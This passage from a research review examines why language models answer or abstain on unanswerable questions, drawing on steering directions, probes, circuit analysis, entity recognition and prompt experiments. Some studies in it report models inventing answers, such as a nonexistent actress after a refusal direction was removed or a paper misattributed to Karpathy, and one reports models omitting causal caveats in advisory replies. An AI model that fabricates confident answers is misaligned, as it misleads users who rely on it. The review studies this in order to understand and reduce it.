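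The three directions were distinct but not independent. At the layers where each worked best, the cosine was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values are small, but a push of length 16 along the harm direction still moves the hidden state about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction, and direct pushes of 2 to 4 units along that direction already had a noticeable effect.

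Because of this overlap, an attempt to reduce safety refusals could also make a model invent more answers. The model originally expressed uncertainty when asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who does not exist.

The harm and missing-knowledge directions each affected abstention on the other two kinds of prompt, but the ambiguity direction affected it on missing-knowledge prompts and not on harmful ones. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot explain this asymmetry on its own. One possible reason is that the model declined every harmful request without steering, which suggests a margin too large for a small change to overcome.

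Itai and colleagues discuss two other studies that emphasize what the directions share. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a dominant common component, with differences emerging mainly in late layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction* (2026) found that directions for different kinds of refusal were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. If these findings hold, steering mostly changes a model's general tendency to decline, so an increase in abstention is weak evidence that a direction represents answerability in particular.

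### Readable without steering, and the reverse

Subhnil and colleagues report that *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could predict correctness in every model tested, but steering two models along the probe's direction did not consistently make them more accurate. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the signal the probes detect is useful for diagnosis but does not cause the errors.

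Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest two other explanations. The probe's direction may be a poor choice for steering, and the mean difference might have worked better. Accuracy is also hard to improve by steering, because a model that lacks the right answer cannot produce it however its confidence changes. Even if steering did not correct the model's errors, it might have made the model withhold them.

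A direction can also change the reply without separating the classes. In the example at the start of this section, the classes differ only in the first entry and the reply depends only on the second. Adding to the second entry would change the reply, but a probe that read only that entry could not tell the classes apart. Itai and colleagues found a milder case with ambiguity. The ratio of the gap between the two classes to the spread within them rose in the middle layers to 1.15 for missing knowledge and 2.65 for harm. It showed no notable rise for ambiguity, but the ambiguity direction still changed abstention. Earlier work they cite did detect ambiguity with linear probes.

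*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which Subhnil and colleagues cite, concerns function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task such as translating a word. According to its title, these operate "beyond the logit lens". The logit lens applies the model's output weights to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens are already likely. This is a narrower test than training a probe, so a classifier fitted to labelled examples may still decode a direction that the logit lens cannot.

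## Where the signal is lost between hidden state and output

Steering adds a vector from outside the model, so it doesn't reveal which of the model's own parts normally make it more likely to answer. Nguyen and colleagues looked for those parts in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions each from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, half of them unanswerable.

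### The margin and its parts

The first-token margin Δ compares the most likely first token of an answer with the most likely of 17 tokens that open an abstention. Its sign nearly always matches the full reply, so Δ is close to a direct measure of the model's decision. But as a score for answerability, Δ had a mean AUROC of only 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Its sign indicated an answer for 27.3% of the unanswerable questions and an abstention for 29.4% of the answerable ones, a selectivity of 43 points. On KUQ its mean AUROC was 0.79, lower than the 0.94 that Kamiński and colleagues obtained from the words of the question alone.

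Nguyen and colleagues point out that Δ is computed from the final hidden state, so if Δ separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, the hidden state must carry information about answerability. But separation across the whole set of questions does not show that the hidden state carried this information for the particular questions the model wrongly answered.

To trace Δ back to its sources, they used the fact that every part of the model adds its output to the residual stream. These parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Since Δ is roughly a weighted sum of the final hidden state, it splits into one contribution per part:

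Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, with v_k = d·c_k

Here c_k is the output of part k, d contains the weights of that sum, and κ is the sum of the remaining terms. A positive v_k favours answering. The split is approximate because the model rescales its hidden state before the last step, and the method treats that scaling as fixed.

One question in KUQ is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ labels it unanswerable because it is an open research problem. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, which is a fairly reasonable reply. The margin in favour of answering was +7.94, and a single MLP layer contributed +8.27 of it. Everything else together contributed −0.33, slightly favouring abstention.

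### Which components matter

The contributions v_k measure only direct effects on the output, and a component can also act by changing what later components compute. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested many components together. They picked 72 to 87 candidates per model, chosen for how much their average contribution differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. They gave each candidate a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and trained the gates while leaving the model's weights alone:

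1. They adjusted the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued with an added pressure to open every gate. A gate that stayed mostly closed marked an "abstention-promoting" component.
3. Starting from the same result, they instead added a pressure to close every gate. A gate that stayed mostly open marked a "commitment-promoting" component, meaning one that favours answering.

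They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, numbered 16 to 64 per model, or 2.0% to 11.8% of the total. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same sign as the full margin on 88.4% of test questions.

The names "abstention-promoting" and "commitment-promoting" are misleading, because the training sorts components by whether they contribute more to Δ on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by whether they favour answering or abstaining. In an example from the paper, a component that adds 0.3 to Δ on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it favours answering in both cases. Conversely, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as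 commitment-promoting, although it is an ideal abstention signal, because the training would keep its gate open.

### Early answering and late abstention

Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows when the decision forms. Through about the first 80% of the layers, the running total favoured answering, both for the unanswerable questions the models declined and for those they answered. It then fell sharply below zero for the declined questions, while for the answered ones it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then also began to fall.

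Probes often detect answerability near the middle layers, so the information seems to be available well before it affects the model's first word. This is the best evidence for where the signal is lost, though late layers may determine any next token, not just the first.

The positions of the two groups fit the same pattern, but less clearly. At 60% depth, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in all ten models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.6 in eight of them. The other two had no abstention-promoting components by that depth. But in Gemma 3 4B, the groups' average positions differed by only 2% of the model's depth, compared with 13% in Gemma 3 12B and 14% in Llama 3.1 8B.

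Nguyen and colleagues conclude that support for answering builds up early and that the abstention-promoting components act too late and too weakly to overturn it. They tested this by removing and amplifying each group of components.

Removing the abstention-promoting components turned abstentions into answers on 17.1% of test questions and answers into abstentions on 7.8%. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini account for most of that difference. In the other eight models, the two rates averaged 9.2% and 9.5%, and in four of the ten models the removal produced more new abstentions than new answers. The removal lowered Δ's AUROC for separating the two kinds of question by only 0.03.

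Removing the commitment-promoting components turned abstentions into answers on 31.7% of questions and answers into abstentions on only 3.4%, although it should have made the models abstain more. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after removing the same number of random components. Some of the components labeled commitment-promoting may actually signal abstention. Damage to the model could also explain part of the shift, because the margin counts any output that doesn't start with one of the 17 abstention tokens as an answer, even nonsense.

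Amplification is more revealing. The table shows the error rates on the test questions when the researchers tripled the output of each group.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 38 points |
| Abstention-promoting × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 39 points |
| Commitment-promoting × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 37 points |

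Tripling the signal from the abstention-promoting components raised abstention by about 10 points on both answerable and unanswerable questions. If the signal had been accurate but too weak, abstention should have risen mainly on the unanswerable ones. As with steering along a single direction, the change affected how readily the models abstained but hardly affected which questions they declined. Some late components do seem to promote abstention, but this experiment gives little reason to think that strengthening them would make the models better at choosing which questions to decline.

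Amplifying the commitment-promoting components 100 times or more almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions that the models had declined. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components did not change the outcome for most wrongly answered questions. At that strength, the model's rescaling step removes nearly everything except the amplified output, so the test measures which tokens that output favours by itself. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so even a meaningless output would usually favour answering. The researchers used random components as a control for their ablations, but not for their amplifications.

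### A policy trained on the components

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict answerability from the contributions of the circuit's components. Their policy abstains when the predicted probability that a question is answerable falls below a tuned threshold. It was right on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than using the sign of Δ, and it abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%.

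The policy is in effect another probe that reads component contributions instead of the entries of a hidden state. A logistic regression on the same inputs gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from reweighting the contributions. The choice of components also matters, since a network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%. But HaMI, an earlier detector that reads full hidden states during the reply, reached 79.2% without a circuit.

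The average also hides large differences between the question sets. Half the test questions are unanswerable, so the published accuracy and false-abstention rates are enough to calculate how many unanswerable questions each method would answer.

| Question set | Accuracy, Δ → policy | Answerable declined | Unanswerable answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 71% → 92% | 24% → 7% | 35% → 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 67% → 74% | 25% → 12% | 42% → 39% |
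| MuSiQue | 70% → 77% | 47% → 19% | 12% → 26% |

The policy prevents many unsupported answers only on KUQ, where vocabulary alone separates the two halves of the dataset well. On SQuAD 2.0 it mostly lets the model answer more of the answerable questions. On MuSiQue it more than doubles the share of unanswerable questions that would get an answer.

Much of the gain on MuSiQue might not need the circuit at all. Over the full set of 1,000 questions, Δ has a mean AUROC of 0.858 there. If the margins in each class were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold on Δ would give an accuracy of

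Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.858) / √2) = Φ(0.757) ≈ 0.78

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. That is about what the policy achieves. The estimate may be slightly generous, because Δ with its threshold at zero did somewhat worse on the test half than on the full set. On KUQ the same calculation gives only 0.71, so a better threshold cannot explain the improvement there.

Without retraining, the policy raised average accuracy on SelfAware from 67% to 76% across the ten models and two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters. This is some evidence that the policy transfers, though probes trained on SelfAware itself are nearly always right.

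Labelling replies by their first token causes another problem. In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures lose their seats in parliament, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as an unsupported answer because it doesn't open with an abstention token, but a reader could take it as correcting the false premise. The circuit's contributions summed to −5.22, favouring abstention, while Δ was +1.37, so whatever produced the reply was mostly outside the circuit.

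### Familiar names

Another account starts with whether the model recognises the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

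These features came from the base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants, yet they affected abstention in the chat models. Adding the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the known-name feature only slightly reduced abstention. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so these results don't show what the features do at normal strength.

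In a more informative test, Ferrando and colleagues erased the unknown-name direction by altering the weights so that no component could write along it. Abstention fell sharply, so the model seems to rely on this direction when it abstains. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature to a famous name reduced this attention. The model may therefore abstain on unknown names partly because it retrieves little that it could use as an answer.

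In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and followed how those features influenced one another. One group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for known subjects and known answers suppress this group.

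When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed its default of declining to answer, and it said it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the known-subject features were active and it answered "Basketball". Strengthening those features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known deep learning paper that he did not write. Some of the known-subject features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model abstained. Without any suppression, it abstained on the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

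Lindsey and colleagues found that activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan, and that interesting effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are successes.

Entity recognition could explain why an answerability probe can be almost perfect on SelfAware while the model abstains on so few of its unanswerable questions. Many of those questions concern familiar subjects such as mathematics or transport, which would suppress the model's default of abstaining, while quiz questions about obscure people would not. Entity recognition explains less about SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the answer depends on the passage and the name may be familiar whether or not the question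 is answerable.

The account also reverses the order that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains unless recognition prevents it, whereas the early layers of their ten models favour answering. Both can be true, because a "can't answer" feature may be active in the middle of a model without yet affecting the logits. The studies also used different models and kinds of question.

### Rewards for guessing

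Both accounts describe mechanisms inside a trained model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses why training would produce a model that guesses.

Part of their answer concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have if its probabilities were used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. Statements about facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to sort. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies even if the training data contain no errors and include many examples of "I don't know".

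Later training could correct this, but most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score is 64 if it guesses on the other 40 and 60 if it abstains on them. With a penalty of one point per error, its expected score falls to 28 if it guesses and stays at 60 if it abstains.

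Kalai and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, yet it is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

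This shows that the incentive exists, but not that it caused any particular model to guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the effect of training more directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. Standard reinforcement finetuning, which aims to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding good answers, could cut abstention rates by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems from the SUM dataset made up 10% of the training data, the models regained much of their ability to abstain, with little loss of accuracy on solvable tasks. These results don't show what changed inside the models.

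A bias towards guessing also could explain only some of the errors in the circuit study. It would make models answer too many unanswerable questions, but not decline answerable ones. On MuSiQue, the margin favoured declining for 42% of the answerable questions and answering for only 10% of the unanswerable ones. The main problems there were poor discrimination between the two kinds of question and a tendency to abstain too readily. Rewarding guesses less would not fix either.

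### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Training experiments like that of Shi and colleagues could be much more informative if researchers also ran a probe and measured the margin Δ on the same questions before and after training. If rewards mainly set how readily a model answers, removing the reward for guessing should shift Δ by a similar amount on every question and leave the AUROCs of Δ and the probe about the same. If the model detects unanswerable questions but fails to use that information, training should raise the AUROC of Δ towards that of the probe. If the probe's AUROC rises as well, the model's representation of answerability was also inadequate before training.

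Testing whether entity recognition controls abstention requires questions that vary familiarity and answerability separately. "In which year did Michael Jordan win Wimbledon?" has a famous subject and no answer, while a question about an obscure player's birthplace may have an answer that the model doesn't know. If recognition controls abstention, the model should answer the first and decline the second, even when a probe correctly classifies the first as unanswerable and the second as answerable.

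To test whether the signal is lost in the late layers, researchers could take two unanswerable questions with equal probe scores, one that the model declined and one that it answered, and swap the outputs of the late components between them. If the model's decisions also swap while the middle layers remain unchanged, the late components determine whether it abstains. If the decisions swap only when researchers exchange the hidden states at the subject's name, the model's recognition of the subject is the better explanation.

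## How much a prompt changes compared with the internal signal

A developer can make a model abstain more often by adding an instruction to the prompt, without editing the model's hidden states. Such instructions sometimes change behaviour so much that differences in the internal signal seem unimportant. If this is generally true, the wording of a prompt predicts abstention better than a probe's verdict does.

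To test this claim, we need to measure the abstention rate separately from selectivity, which is how well the model chooses which questions to decline. An instruction given on every question, like a steering vector, could raise the rate without improving selectivity. But an instruction can also ask the model to examine each question, so it could in principle improve selectivity too.

### Telling a model to check the premise

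Wagner measured both effects on 240 CREPE questions, half of them with a false premise. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer in a few words. A second prompt told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. A reply counted as a challenge only if it explicitly denied a premise in one of a fixed set of phrasings.

With the ordinary prompt, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Qwen2.5 7B challenged any premises, partly because replies were limited to 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a correction. With the instruction, both models challenged most of the false premises, but also most of the sound ones. Llama objected to one sound question by claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

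Wagner then gave the instruction only with the 35% of questions that a probe, trained on other CREPE questions, scored as most likely to have a false premise. For comparison, he also gave it with a random 35%. In the table, precision is the share of challenges aimed at false premises, given equal numbers of questions with and without false premises.

| Model | Instruction given on | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged | Selectivity | Precision |
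|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Every question | 74% | 57% | 17 points | 56% |
| Llama | Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 6 points | 57% |
| Llama | Flagged 35% | 42% | 14% | 28 points | 75% |
| Qwen | Every question | 76% | 78% | −2 points | 49% |
| Qwen | Random 35% | 27% | 27% | 0 points | 50% |
| Qwen | Flagged 35% | 41% | 16% | 25 points | 72% |

Giving the instruction on every question raised Llama's overall challenge rate by 66 points and its selectivity by 17. It raised Qwen's challenge rate by 77 points but did not improve its selectivity. The probe gate improved selectivity from 17 to 28 in Llama and from −2 to 25 in Qwen, but it left more false premises unchallenged. Each selectivity figure is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so chance could explain part of Llama's gain, but Qwen's gain is too large to attribute to chance.

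Wagner says the probe roughly triples "challenge precision", but this doesn't fit the usual meaning of precision. In Llama, precision rose from 56% to 75%, a factor of 1.3. In CREPE as a whole, where about a quarter of questions have a false premise, precision would rise from 30% to 50% at the same rates. The tripling may refer to the gated rates, since 42% is three times 14%.

The instruction seems to have drawn on about as much information as Llama could already express. Asking Llama directly whether a question rests on a false premise gave an AUROC of 0.65. Its challenge rates of 74% and 57% under the instruction correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63, if the tendency to challenge is normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. Llama's selectivity of 17 points therefore does not show that the instruction made it better at recognising false premises, since a model that never challenges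 anything has a selectivity of zero even if it can detect them.

Qwen's challenges are harder to reconcile with its direct answers. When Wagner asked it whether questions rested on a false premise, the average probability it gave that a question was fine was 93% for sound questions and 84% for those with false premises. With the instruction, it challenged about three-quarters of both kinds. The wording of the prompt therefore led Qwen to reject premises that it would mostly have accepted if asked about them directly.

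The published rates also allow a rough test of whether the probe predicts what an instructed model will do. The gate flagged about 84 of the 240 questions. With the instruction, Llama challenged about 67 of those 84 (80%) and about 90 of the other 156 (58%), a difference of 22 points. Llama challenged no questions without the instruction, so the instruction raised its overall rate by 66 points. With the instruction, Qwen challenged about 81% of the flagged questions and 75% of the others, a gap small enough to be chance.

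Part of Llama's 22 points arises because the flagged questions more often have false premises, which it challenges more often anyway. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Llama challenged about 17 sound questions among the 84, so at most 67 of the flagged questions had a false premise. At its usual rates, it would have challenged at most

0.74 × 67 + 0.57 × 17 ≈ 59

of the flagged questions, compared with the 67 it did challenge. The score therefore seems to predict challenges even among questions of the same kind, although a difference of eight questions is weak evidence.

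A challenge is useful only if it identifies the right error. Wagner used a language-inference model to compare the challenges with CREPE's corrections and annotated premises, and 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises matched. Llama therefore gave an explicit and apparently correct challenge to only 39% of false premises, even with the instruction on every question. If the same share of gated challenges were correct, the figure with the gate would be about 22%. The true figures may be higher because the comparison can miss correct replies that are worded differently.

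Liu and colleagues got a similar benefit from using a probe to decide when to tell reasoning models to abstain. In both studies, the instruction made the model more likely to decline or object, and the probe provided much of the information about when it should.

### Paraphrases of the same instruction

The phrasing of an instruction can matter even when its meaning stays the same. In the experiment with stated confidence thresholds, Kumaran and colleagues first gave Gemma 3 27B the prompt they had used for GPT-4o. The instructions were to estimate confidence silently, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking another model for help. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on about a third at higher ones.

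The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, where a model following the instruction should almost always abstain, 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%. The prompt they chose for the main experiment produced an abstention rate of 100% and differs from the original only in small ways, such as "Begin by judging" in place of "First rate".

Gemma's failure to respond to the first prompt is therefore weak evidence about whether it had a usable confidence signal. If the researchers had tested only that prompt, they might have concluded that Gemma could not use its confidence to follow a threshold. The main Gemma results, by contrast, come from the one wording out of 20 that produced the most abstention, so they show what the model can do with a favourable prompt. A user's own wording may work much less well.

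These paraphrase results show only how often Gemma abstained. Testing whether wording also affects selectivity would require knowing which questions Gemma declined under each paraphrase at intermediate thresholds. Two prompts could both produce 50% abstention even if the model declined the questions it was least sure about under one and declined almost at random under the other.

With the chosen wording, the threshold alone predicted Gemma's decisions with a pseudo-R² of 0.342, and adding its original confidence raised this only to 0.368. This is weaker evidence that the prompt dominates than it appears, because a predictor that varies more will usually explain more. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100%, while confidence varied only as much as it happened to across the questions.

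The measured effect of a prompt depends partly on how widely the prompt is varied. In GPT-4o's results, each extra point of threshold raised the log-odds of abstention by 0.0327, and each extra point of confidence lowered them by 0.0582. To compare the two, Kumaran and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable, about 32 points for the threshold and 19 for confidence. The results were 1.03 and 1.09, so the two effects appear almost equal. If the thresholds had been only 40%, 50% and 60%, their standard deviation would have been about 8 points and the effect of the prompt would have fallen to 0.27, even if GPT-4o had responded to each threshold in the same way.

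Dividing one coefficient by the other avoids this problem. The ratio is the number of threshold points needed to cancel one point of confidence, and a model that compared the two correctly would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek 671B and 0.66 for Gemma. By this measure, the instruction had a larger effect than the signal only in Gemma, the model for which the researchers had selected the prompt.

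### Prompts that encourage or suppress caution

Developers often put general instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one that encouraged models to abstain in the situations their benchmark covers. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, and the share of abstentions that were appropriate (abstention precision) did not fall significantly.

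If a prompt makes a model abstain more often and precision stays the same, selectivity rises. Suppose a model declines 40% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones, in equal numbers, so its precision is 80%. If a prompt raises the first rate to 60% and precision stays at 80%, the second rate must be 15%, and selectivity, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 30 points to 45. A model that only became more willing to abstain would usually lose some precision, because it would start to decline questions where the case for abstaining was weaker. The system prompt may therefore have slightly improved the models' choice of questions to decline, although the statistical test could have missed a small fall in precision. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that such a prompt can make up for a model's failure to reason about uncertainty.

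A prompt can also reduce caution without mentioning it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on six business scenarios in which a correlation did not justify a causal claim. In one, employees wrote reports faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflows at the same time. One version of each prompt asked for an academic analysis of the causal relationship, and the other asked for advice that a manager could present at a meeting.

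A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific obstacle to the causal claim, such as a confounder or reverse causation. This is related to abstention, but a cautious reply could still give advice. Across the four models, 235 of 240 academic replies were cautious, compared with 35 of 240 advisory ones. All but one of those 35 came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user had already chosen a course of action or wanted help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 replies was cautious.

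Okumura followed each advisory reply with the prompt "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." When the first reply had lacked caution, the next one was cautious in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. He interprets this as evidence that the advisory context suppressed an ability the models still had.

The models were clearly able to identify the confounder, but they may not have used that ability during the first reply. A model might detect the confounder and not mention it, or it might check for one only when asked. Both would produce the same replies. A probe could help distinguish them by testing whether the hidden states represent the confounder before the follow-up, but outside researchers can't run that test on these models because their weights are not public.

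The two prompts also differ in more than setting. The academic prompt and the follow-up both explicitly ask about causal relationships, which points the model to the problem. A fairer test of context would mention causality in both versions or in neither. Caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment measures only how often the models were cautious. They might have raised the same doubts about a well-run randomised trial, and then the academic prompt would have made them more sceptical without making them better at telling strong evidence from weak. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the replies, including its own, but it agreed with Okumura on 90% of the 50 that he also rated.

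*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that moving an "Unknown" option between first, second and third place changed abstention only modestly in three frontier models. It also reports that accuracy on answerable questions fell by 19.8 points between two test conditions, while the share of cases where a classifier could not recover the correct answer from the written reasoning rose by only 2.6 points. This resembles a gap between what a model works out and what it answers, but hidden states may behave differently from written reasoning.

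### Asking the model what it needs to know

If a general instruction mostly changes the abstention rate, a more detailed procedure might do more for selectivity. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested a method in which the model first lists the pieces of information it would need to answer the question, then scores its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average score reaches a threshold, the model answers using the pieces it accepted. Otherwise it abstains.

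Şenol tested the new method on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, with eleven models that included Llama 3 8B, GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning and no option to abstain, the models answered 13.1% of the questions wrongly. With the new method and a threshold of 0.9, they answered 8.9% wrongly and abstained on 12.3%. All eleven models gave fewer wrong answers with the new method.

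The method abstained on about 100 questions per model. The model's ordinary answer had been wrong on 31% of these and right on the rest. If we treat the questions each model originally got wrong as the ones it should decline, the method abstained on about 31 of the roughly 107 questions it should have declined (29%) and about 69 of the 710 it should have answered (10%). Selectivity, the difference between these rates, was therefore roughly 20 points.

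On 300 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, five of the models answered 41.2% wrong with ordinary reasoning. With the new method, they answered 27.4% wrong and abstained on 17%. If the method left all the other answers unchanged, the models abstained on about a third of the questions they had previously answered wrong and 5% of those they had answered right. The difference between these two rates, or selectivity, is about 28 points.

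These results suggest that a prompt can produce selective abstention, at least when the aim is to avoid mistakes on questions that have answers. They do not show that the self-questioning is responsible, because the comparison prompts forced the models to answer and Şenol did not test a simple prompt that allowed abstention. The models might have been nearly as selective with one added sentence telling them they could decline. He also did not test paraphrases of the instructions, and Gemma's results show that wording can matter a great deal.

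This method uses the prompt mainly to get confidence scores from the model, then applies a rule to those scores to determine whether it answers or abstains. It works like a probe gate that uses stated confidence instead of hidden states. The threshold gives only coarse control over abstention. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased abstention only from 5.4% to 6.2%, because the models' scores were bunched together, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubled the abstention rate.

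### Why prompt and signal are hard to compare

A prompt can affect a reply only by changing the model's internal activations. An instruction to abstain when unsure might leave the answerability signal unchanged and make later layers more sensitive to it. Or it might push every question's hidden state towards "unanswerable", so that the probe's scores rise along with abstention. In that case, comparing the prompt's effect with the signal's would count the same change twice.

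Kumaran and colleagues found this kind of overlap in GPT-4o. When they measured its confidence before mentioning any threshold, abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence and 0.63 with the threshold. When they measured confidence under the threshold prompt itself, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. The threshold seemed to have almost no effect of its own, because the later measure of confidence already reflected it. This is partly arithmetic, since the later measure is the highest probability given to a real answer, which has to fall when the abstention option takes most of the total. Someone who used only the later measure could conclude that the signal explains nearly all of the abstention, although the experimenters had changed abstention by changing the prompt.

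A fair comparison would put the same questions to the model with and without the instruction, and fit one regression to all the decisions:

log-odds of abstaining = a + b·s + c·I + d·s·I

Here s is the probe's score, where higher means "more unanswerable", and I is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures how strongly abstention follows the score without the instruction, c measures how much the instruction raises abstention at a score of zero, and d measures how much the instruction changes the relationship between the score and abstention.

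The interaction term d is needed because selectivity in percentage points can rise without it. Suppose a = −3, b = 0.5 and c = 4, and that unanswerable questions score +1 and answerable ones −1:

| Case | Unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8% | 3% | 5 points |
| Instruction, d = 0 | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Instruction, d = 1 | 92% | 38% | 55 points |

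With d = 0, selectivity quadruples even though the model depends on the score exactly as before. The model abstained so rarely at first that its tendency to decline unanswerable questions hardly showed. The instruction makes abstention follow the signal more closely only in the last row. Llama's rise from 0 to 17 points on CREPE could come from more abstention overall or from abstention that follows the signal more closely.

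Where the researchers read the score also matters. In the models discussed here, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction comes after the question, it cannot change the hidden state at the question's last token or the score a probe gives there. A second reading at the end of the prompt would show whether the instruction shifts the score. If c shrinks when the second score replaces the first, the instruction probably works partly by changing the signal, or something closely related to it.

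Such an experiment would need several paraphrases of the instruction, because a single wording could give an unrepresentative result, as Gemma's first prompt did. It would also need both answerable and unanswerable questions, and a model that sometimes abstains without being told to.

No published study appears to have fitted this regression with a probe's score. The closest is the threshold experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, which includes both the instruction and confidence in one statistical model. However, it uses output confidence instead of a probe's score, has no interaction term and contains only answerable questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also studies instructions, testing how ten open models respond to stated scoring rules. Wagner's CREPE experiment has most of the necessary data, including probe scores and replies to both prompts. But the models never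 challenged a premise under the ordinary prompt, so b and c cannot be estimated. Allowing longer replies under the ordinary prompt might solve this, if the models then challenged some premises unasked.

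## What happens when the probe makes the decision

A system built around a model can act on the model's answerability signal even if the model does not. The system runs a probe on each question and uses the score to decide whether to show the user the model's answer. Since the probe's verdict then determines the behaviour, the practical questions are how often the verdict is right and whether a rule that needs less compute would work as well.

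Building such a system takes four steps:

1. Train the probe on labelled questions.
2. Choose a threshold on a second set of questions, because a probe usually separates its own training questions too well.
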